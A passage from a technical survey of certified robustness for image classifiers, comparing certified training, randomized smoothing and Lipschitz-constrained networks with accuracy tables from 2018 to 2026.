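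CROWN-IBP, from 2019, is a compromise that uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the final scores. In later reruns on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was lower than plain IBP's at both radii, with 53.97% against 56.18% at 2/255 and 32.59% against 34.97% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes, it was ahead, with 22.14% against 19.82%. Looser bounds are therefore not always better for training, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, cites recent work suggesting that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more, if researchers can solve the optimisation problems.

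### The convex relaxation barrier

Tighter bounds also bring limited gains when the network is fixed. In 2019 Salman and colleagues studied the large class of verifiers that replace each ReLU separately with a convex region, the tightest of which is the triangle. They solved the resulting linear programs exactly for normally and robustly trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This barely narrowed the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, a limit they called a convex relaxation barrier.

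The same barrier limits the bounds on the two-unit network from the previous section, y = h₁ − 2h₂. The network's true maximum is 1, but without a split the linear bounds got no lower than 1.5, and no method that relaxes each unit separately can do better. At x = 1, where the true network has h₁ = 1, the triangle for the first unit allows h₁ = 1.5 and the triangle for the second allows h₂ = 0, so y = 1.5 satisfies every constraint.

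Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting units, but it is also possible to constrain several units together. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a relaxation that does this by also tracking products between units. It gave tighter bounds than earlier relaxations, and useful guarantees on three networks trained without it in mind. The method is hard to scale because the number of pairs of units grows so quickly. The 1.2-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network has 47,000 hidden units, which form about a billion pairs.

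Certified training avoids the barrier by changing the network's weights. Salman and colleagues' result concerns how much a relaxation can prove for given weights, so other weights could still make even interval bounds nearly exact. Gowal and colleagues had already found such weights for perturbations of up to 8/255, but their network misclassified half of all unaltered images.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

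Later methods recover some of that lost accuracy by relaxing the bound during training. SABR, published in 2022, first attacks the picture to find a harmful input. It then computes interval bounds over a smaller box around that input, instead of over every input within the full radius. In De Palma's reruns, the box's radius was one hundredth of the full radius at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255.

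MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in work published in 2024, simply averages the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_interval

Setting α = 0 trains on attacks alone, and α = 1 gives plain IBP. The best value depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even that small a weight on the interval loss has a strong effect on training, because the loss is very large when the bounds are loose.

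The losses used in SABR and MTL-IBP are not true upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that a network is robust. Robustness has to be verified after training with branch and bound, an exact method. Wong and Kolter had thought exact methods "highly unlikely to ever scale" to problems like ImageNet and offered bound-based training as the alternative. The best results for ReLU networks now depend on both bound-based training and exact verification.

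These methods are hard to compare because their results depend heavily on tuning. Mao and colleagues used their software library, CTBench, to retrain networks with the main methods under common conditions, and usually got better results than the original papers reported. Most of the field now uses CNN-7, a seven-layer network that closely resembles the 17-million-parameter network from 2018. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

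| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random projections, 2018 | 68.28 / 53.89 | 28.67 / 21.78 |
| IBP, 2018 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 |
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |

At a radius of 2/255, mixing attacks into training raised certified accuracy by eight points and clean accuracy by eleven over well-tuned IBP. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by almost six points but certified accuracy by only 0.13. Most of the progress in certified accuracy at 8/255 since 2018 came from better training with the original method.

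### Distillation and the 2026 results

Networks trained only on attacks are more accurate and harder to fool than networks trained for certification, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. De Palma compared the two kinds on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The attack-trained network had 78.16% clean accuracy and withstood a standard set of attacks on 41.62% of pictures, but the verifier certified none of the 500 pictures tested. The network trained for certification had 55.13% clean accuracy and withstood the attacks on 36.80% of pictures, and the verifier certified 35.8% of the same 500.

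Distillation is meant to combine the strengths of training on attacks and training on bounds. The network to be certified, called the student, learns to imitate an attack-trained teacher network while keeping its own interval bounds tight. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, while in AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it imitates the teacher's final class probabilities.

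| Method, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, competition network | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

The last row comes from the 2026 verification competition, for which Konstantin Kaulen trained CNN-7 networks with MTL-IBP and no teacher. At 2/255, his network beats both distillation methods in clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, it has the highest clean accuracy and is within 0.35 points of the best certified accuracy. The verifiers and time limits differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that careful training with an older loss can work as well as distillation.

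De Palma has controlled evidence that distillation helps. Over six training runs at 2/255, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, while certified accuracy went from 34.89% to 35.05%, a change well within the variation between runs. De Palma also tuned settings on the evaluation images, as earlier papers had done, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point even less reliable.

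The two distillation papers report different results for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and software and got a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's figure. AD-CERT reached 65.20% under the same conditions. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might close part of the gap. AD-CERT's best published result is about half a point higher than CC-Dist's.

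Results for Kaulen's networks also now depend heavily on the verifier. Ladner and colleagues report results for six of the networks, three of standard width and three wider, each tested on 10,000 pictures. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per check and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Those timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

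Almost half of the timeouts, 1,433, came from the wide CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 85.37% and its certified accuracy is 60.28%, almost six points below that of the standard-width network. If every input that timed out were in fact robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard-width network's would be 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but there are too many timeouts to tell. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

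At a radius of 8/255, a faster verifier would make little difference. Only 134 checks timed out on the standard-width network, so its certified accuracy could not exceed 36.83% even if all of them had succeeded. The limit comes from the network or its training. SortNet, which has a built-in sensitivity limit and no ordinary ReLU layers, reaches 40.39% at this radius, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited in this regime.

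### ImageNet at reduced size

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first certified network on ImageNet, using all 1,000 classes but shrinking the images to 64 × 64. The network had 8 million parameters. At a radius of 1/255, its clean accuracy was 15.96% and its certified accuracy was 6.13%, both well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Ordinary training in the same experiment gave 51.16% clean accuracy.

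By 2026, CC-Dist had raised these figures to 28.17% and 13.96%. Each training run took about four days on a single graphics processor, and verification took about twelve.

All the ImageNet results in De Palma's comparison of published methods use the same reduced pictures. A full 256 × 256 picture has 16 times as many values. The interval rule would still need only about two passes through the network, so it avoids the obstacle Wong and Kolter described, which was needing one pass per input value. But each unit's radius is a sum over its inputs, and larger pictures usually require deeper networks, where interval errors multiply through more layers. Verification, which already takes three times as long as training, would also become slower.

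The higher certified accuracies that Li and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and ImageNet at 1/255 come from randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates.

Networks trained against computed bounds grew about a hundredfold between late 2017 and late 2018, but the standard CIFAR-10 network has hardly grown since. Certified accuracy on small ImageNet pictures has more than doubled over the same period, but it is still only about one picture in seven, even for the smallest pixel changes that an image file can represent. A useful result on full-size pictures would change this method's label to "partly scaled".

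## Randomized smoothing

Exact verification and certified training both have to track a change to the input through every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier, built from the network. This classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes, whatever the network computes.

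### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian: every input value gets its own random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to class A, and suppose no other class has a probability above p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that A then wins the vote for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

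R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the worst case among all networks that would produce the same vote shares, which is the network that loses A's votes fastest as the picture moves in a given direction. This network is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to that direction. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on A's side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. Moving the picture by 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and moving it by 1 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16, A's guaranteed share drops to 50%, and beyond that another class could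 win. Because this linear classifier is consistent with the votes, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count the votes for that class. From that count it calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. It sets p_B to one minus this bound, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). If the bound is no higher than one half, the program abstains.

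A small sample greatly reduces the radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to A, the bound is about 98.9% and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.15, almost the ideal value. If 99 of 100 votes go to A, the bound is only 91% and the radius is 0.67.

Even when all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1 and so limits the radius.

| Network runs | Largest possible radius | At σ = 0.5 |
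|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. The practical way to certify larger radii is to use more noise, but the network then has to recognise noisier images.

### Why network size drops out

The theorem holds for any base classifier, even a random one. The formula contains only the noise level and two probabilities, with no terms for the network's weights, layers or number of undecided units. Producing a certificate therefore requires only running the network and recording its outputs. If a network takes twice as long to run, it takes twice as long to certify, whereas in exact verification each additional undecided unit can double the search.

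The formula also doesn't depend on the number of inputs. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour picture has an ℓ2 length of about 97, almost 200 times a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the attacker's much smaller change.

Network size still matters indirectly, because the certificates are limited by the network's accuracy on noisy pictures. A classifier trained only on clean pictures usually gets noisy ones wrong, but learning to recognise them is a standard training problem, and larger networks and more data help with it. Certified training, by contrast, restricts the weights to keep the computed bounds tight. When Cohen and colleagues used the same small network design that Wong and colleagues had used with random projections, smoothing gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Smoothing did better still with a larger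 network, which the older method could not handle.

### ImageNet from the start

Smoothing had almost no toy stage. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, tested their version, PixelDP, on five datasets, from MNIST to full-size ImageNet. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noisy scores satisfy the privacy condition with parameters ε and δ, the top class is certain to stay on top when its average score exceeds

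e^(2ε) × (the runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^ε)δ

For ImageNet, "Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy" trained a small noise-removing network, placed it in front of Google's pretrained Inception-v3 and briefly fine-tuned the combination, rather than retraining the classifier from scratch. One such model had 59% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09, and another, trained with more noise, had 40% at 0.2.

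These radii are small partly because the privacy argument certifies a much smaller radius than the votes justify. In a two-class vote with 90% for the winner, it certifies a radius of about 0.4σ, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies 1.3σ. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a PixelDP-style model with ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10, using the same small architecture. Both classify about 81% of unaltered pictures correctly, but at a radius of 0.05 smoothing certifies 75.75% and the privacy method 51.65%.

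Cohen and colleagues used the tighter formula and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. They noted that no other certified defence had proved feasible on full-resolution ImageNet.

The next gain came from changing only the training. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained the base network on pictures altered by an attack. Their attack averages the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of a picture and looks for a change that lowers the average for the correct class, whereas an attack on the network itself only has to fool a single run. Training against this attack raised certified accuracy to 56% at a radius of 0.5. They kept the same certificate but gave a shorter proof of it, which treats smoothing as a limit on the classifier's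 sensitivity.

### Removing the noise first

Both of those methods need a specially trained classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an unchanged classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier. Smoothing a pretrained ResNet-50 certified 4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 without the denoiser and 33% with it.

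Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer as well as the picture's appearance. This training requires access to the classifier's gradients, but a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers did almost as well, at 31%. The method could therefore protect a classifier that the user could only query, and they demonstrated this on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

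The denoiser was the weak part, but work on image generation soon produced better ones. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn by removing noise from pictures at many noise levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a published classifier with 305 million, without training either. They matched σ to the corresponding diffusion step, rescaled the noisy picture, denoised it once and classified the result. This certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

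| Method | Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | Small denoiser plus Inception-v3 | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 trained on noise | 67.0% | 49.0% |
| Attack-trained smoothing, 2019 | ResNet-50 trained on attacks and noise | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | Custom denoiser plus ordinary ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 33.0% |
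| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Diffusion model plus ordinary classifier | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The figures, including the one for PixelDP, come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues. The gain in the last step is not due to the method alone, because their classifier was trained on more data than the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5, a classifier trained on extra data reached 63.0%, and one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. The older specialised methods reached about 60% without extra data, so off-the-shelf denoising beat them only with the classifier trained on extra data.

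They also investigated why diffusion models make good denoisers by training several on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and classifying the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Denoising in many small steps, as in image generation, made the results worse. The images looked sharper, but the model had added details that were not in the originals, sometimes from another class.

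The same work shows how the noise level trades accuracy for radius. All the figures below are for ImageNet with 10,000 runs per picture.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes can't certify a radius above 0.80 at σ = 0.25 or 1.60 at σ = 0.5. The classifier's prediction may still hold at those distances. To reach a radius of 0.5, the winning class needs about 98% of the votes at σ = 0.25 but only 84% at σ = 0.5. However, the noisier images at σ = 0.5 are harder to classify, and the lower requirement doesn't make up for this. At a radius of 3, the denoising approach also falls behind specially trained networks, the best of which reached 23.4%.

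Randomized smoothing has scaled by the definition used here. It works on full-size ImageNet images with models totalling 857 million parameters, and it still gives a probabilistic certificate for the ℓ2 norm, as it did originally. It is also the only method so far that scaled largely by using models other people had built for other purposes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on certifying larger radii and reducing computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones the classifier learned from, which is one cause of the losses at high noise.

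*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate denoiser. It trains a single network to give a picture nearly the same internal representation at neighbouring noise levels, and to give different pictures different representations, then fine-tunes it to classify noisy pictures directly. On ImageNet, the network certified 5.3 percentage points more pictures than the diffusion approach on average across radii, and up to 11.6 points more at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. The gain cannot simply be added to the 71.1%, because it is an average and the rerun of the diffusion approach used a weaker classifier. Accuracy was still rising with model size at the largest size tested.

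Another improvement is to choose σ separately for each picture, so that easy pictures get more noise and larger radii. But the original theorem assumes the same σ everywhere near the input. If an attacker's small change could alter σ, the certificate would fail, so σ must also stay constant within the radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes this approach, using an extra network to choose σ, and reports good results at small and large radii simultaneously. For ImageNet, it still uses the diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues combined in 2022.

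### What a certificate costs

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 runs of a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the usual test set of 50,000 pictures would have taken about 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. Certification remained slow even as hardware became cheaper, because the base classifiers also grew. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per picture for one method that runs a diffusion model in several steps, even with only 10,000 noisy copies. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing cover at most 1,000 pictures.

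Classifying a picture without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 runs, the 2019 classifier took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close, but on only 1% with 10,000 runs. An attacker can exploit this with a change that is slightly smaller than the certified radius and brings the vote near a tie. The classifier may then abstain, but it does not give a wrong answer.

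Certification may also need fewer runs. A thousand unanimous votes at σ = 0.25 are enough to certify a radius of 0.62. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how the certified radius shrinks as the number of samples falls, and applies the method to models that combine images and text.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid most of the runs. It approximates the network near the picture by a linear function, works out how the noise would spread the network's scores, and samples votes from the resulting distribution instead of from the network. The paper reports nearly a tenfold saving in general and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

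This gives up part of what made smoothing attractive. In the original method, the only source of error is random sampling, and the confidence bound covers it. Here the votes come from an approximation of the network, and the bound doesn't account for the approximation's error. Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that the certificates remain valid, but they derive the linear formula for small noise, and the noise on an ImageNet picture is large. Their results should be kept separate from ordinary smoothing certificates until someone has compared the two on the same pictures, using a very large number of votes from the network itself.

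The other drawback is that each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a thousand of them may include a false one. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the risk takes many more runs. But lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the ceiling at 100,000 runs only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the runs restores it. Lecuyer and colleagues identify a more practical danger. An attacker who can submit the same altered picture many times, or who controls the source of the random numbers, can raise the chance of a false certificate.

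Deterministic methods currently certify fewer images than smoothing does. The two-billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues produces a deterministic certificate from a single run, but it certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 54.3% for smoothing with the diffusion model.

### The limit for ℓ∞ radii

Everything so far concerns the ℓ2 norm. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of one brightness step.

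Lecuyer and colleagues had found their ℓ∞ guarantees too weak to be practical and hoped for tighter bounds. In 2020 three groups proved that neither tighter bounds nor replacing Gaussian noise with another kind could help much. Kumar and colleagues showed that if every input value receives independent noise from the same distribution, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input values, d, grows. Blum and colleagues allowed any noise distribution and showed that certifying an ℓ∞ radius r for every possible base classifier requires noise of order r√d on 99% of the input values. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any method that uses only the vote shares.

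A simple classifier shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the base network classifies pictures only by their average brightness. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the average by r. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value mostly cancels out in the average of d values, where its standard deviation is only σ/√d. To hide the attacker's change, σ must therefore be at least about r√d. The attacker can also choose whether to raise or lower each value, which gives 2ᵈ possible patterns. Adding the same random shift to every value would hide a uniform change, but no noise of moderate size hides all the patterns.

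The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 12. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, certifying that radius would take noise with σ = 3.2. This is more than three times the whole range from black to white, and accuracy already falls to 60% at σ = 1.

At small radii, smoothing's ℓ2 guarantees are still competitive when converted to ℓ∞ guarantees. For example, Li and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 38.2% for smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. That radius corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5, where Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1%.

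These theorems limit what can be proved from votes alone. They do not show that large networks are vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes, since a smoothed classifier may withstand much larger changes than its certificate covers. They also do not apply to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

The ℓ∞ radius does not have to shrink toward zero as image resolution increases. When an image goes from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224, sixteen pixels replace each old one, and averaging the sixteen cuts the noise to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues argue that a network could then tolerate four times as much noise, which would make the ℓ2 radius four times larger. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the input dimension d, which also grows fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. This holds only if the extra pixels mostly repeat information already in the smaller image.

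The theorems do not apply to methods that use the network's internal structure. One such method, SortNet, limits by design how much the network's output can change when its input changes. It reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Certifying that radius through an ℓ2 guarantee would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best model of Carlini and colleagues had 36.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

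## Networks with a built-in sensitivity limit

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs per picture because it treats the network as a black box of unknown sensitivity. Another family of methods builds the network so that its sensitivity has a known limit. A single ordinary run then gives both an answer and a certificate with no built-in chance of being wrong.

### From a score gap to a radius

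Suppose a classifier's whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, so that moving the input by a distance r moves the scores by at most L × r. The answer changes only when a rival's score catches up with the leading one. The smallest movement that achieves this lowers the leading score and raises the rival's by the same amount. If the gap between them is M, each score moves by M/2, and the list of scores moves by M/√2. The input must therefore move by at least

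R = M / (L√2)

For example, suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3 and 2. The shortest way for them to meet is for each to move by 0.5, to 2.5, a total distance of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Because L = 1, the picture must also change by at least this distance to alter the answer, which is five times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255.

Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the gap and the constant L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Most designers therefore fix L at 1 and train for large gaps. In an ordinary network, a large gap gives little assurance of robustness. Brau and colleagues show this on one CIFAR-10 picture, where an ordinary network's gap of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

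### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the most its weights can stretch any vector. A ReLU's constant is 1. Ten linear layers, each with a norm of 2, give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With that bound, a gap of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.0007, less than a fifth of one brightness step in a single pixel value.

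The true constant may be far smaller than the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' norms. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first of two values and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has a norm of 2, but each pair cancels out, so ten layers return the input unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, while the bound is 1,024.

This problem disappears if every layer stretches all directions equally. An orthogonal matrix does this because it only rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves their length. A stack of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1 at any depth, and no direction shrinks, which helps the network keep its score gaps large. ReLUs shorten vectors by setting negative values to zero, so many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which puts the larger value in each pair first and discards neither.

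### Three ways to impose the limit

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero only when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues explain that one gradient descent step on the penalty, with the right step size, turns a stretch factor s into s(1 + (1 − s²)/2). A factor of 1.1 becomes 0.985, and a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69. Enough steps would bring every factor to 1, but the weights change throughout training, and repeating the whole correction each time takes too much computation. A few steps leave the matrix close to orthogonal but set no firm limit on its norm. Small excesses multiply across layers, so twenty layers that each have a norm of 1.05 give the network a sensitivity bound of 2.65.

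GloRo, a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, also works through the loss but does not require each norm to be 1. It estimates the norms, multiplies them, and adds an extra class that means "not certified". The extra class's score is the highest score any other class could reach, relative to the top class, within the chosen radius. Training the network to avoid the extra class both widens the gaps between class scores and lowers the norms. GloRo needs little extra time or memory, but its certificates are only as good as its norm estimates.

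A reparameterised layer builds the limit into a formula. Training adjusts a table of free numbers θ, and the formula turns them into weights that satisfy the limit whatever their values. The Cayley layer first computes A = θ − θᵀ and then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

which is always orthogonal. For a layer with two inputs, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is a. Setting a = 1 gives a quarter turn.

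Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … instead. The full series is also a rotation, but a program can compute only finitely many terms. Stopping after A²/2 with a = 1 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%. Adding terms reduces the error but makes the layer slower, even after training, because SOC recomputes the series for every input. SLL layers, which are not exactly orthogonal, subtract a correction from the input to give x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), where D contains scaling factors large enough to keep the whole layer's constant at or below 1.

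These formulas require a lot of computation for convolutions. The Cayley layer has to apply a Fourier transform to the picture and invert a matrix for every frequency. *Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cayley and SOC layers do not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224 pictures. Precision is another difficulty. A related layer called LOT computes a matrix square root by repeated approximation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a common choice of starting weights left LOT non-orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

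LipNeXt, the 2026 design with up to two billion parameters, optimises the orthogonal matrices directly. The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation, exp(Δ). SOC uses the same exponential, but the rotation in a training step is tiny. With a = 0.03 in place of 1, stopping the series after the squared term causes an error of about one part in ten million. Hu and colleagues report that each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

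The architecture is restricted because nobody has found a way to do this for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore moves information between neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels, a sixteenth of the total in each of four directions. Without any shifts, certified accuracy dropped to 53.6%.

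LipNeXt trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that current hardware handles very quickly. LiResNet, the network from *Scaling in Depth*, sometimes overflowed in that format and needed 32 bits. Lai and colleagues' BRONet uses Fourier transforms, whose complex numbers take up about as much memory as 64-bit numbers. On eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion.

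### The plateau on CIFAR-10

For several years, larger networks of this kind were barely better than smaller ones. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 without extra training data, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. CPL is a reparameterised layer similar to SLL.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, 2021 | 2 million | 77.0% | 60.0% |
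| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| SOC, 2022 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| LOT, 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| CPL, 2022 | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LiResNet, 2023 | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |

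The SLL network has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the GloRo network, but its certified accuracy is less than five points higher. (*Scaling in Depth* lists SLL's accuracy as 65.8%, a point above the figure used here.) LipNeXt then beat SLL by more than six points with about a quarter of the parameters, so size had not been the main obstacle.

*Scaling in Depth* identifies one cause. In residual networks, the standard design for deep image classifiers, each block adds g(x) to its input x. If g has constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if g's output can point in the same direction as x. If g rotates every vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, the block stretches vectors by √2, but the bound allows a factor of 2. Over 12 such blocks, the bound is 4,096, while the true constant is at most 64.

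LiResNet makes g a plain convolution and moves the non-linear function outside the block. The sum x + g(x) is then a single linear operation, so a program can estimate its norm directly. Hu and colleagues compared three architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same training method. An ordinary convolutional network's certified accuracy fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and the network failed to train with 18. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60% at all three depths. LiResNet's accuracy rose slightly with depth, from 65.5% to 66.3% and then 66.6%.

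Progress has been weaker at larger radii. At 108/255, the best CIFAR-10 result without extra data is still 49.0%, from a 2022 layer called AOL. The smaller LipNeXt reaches 45.9% and the larger one 43.3%. AOL's result comes with a clean accuracy of only 71.6%.

### From ImageNet to two billion parameters

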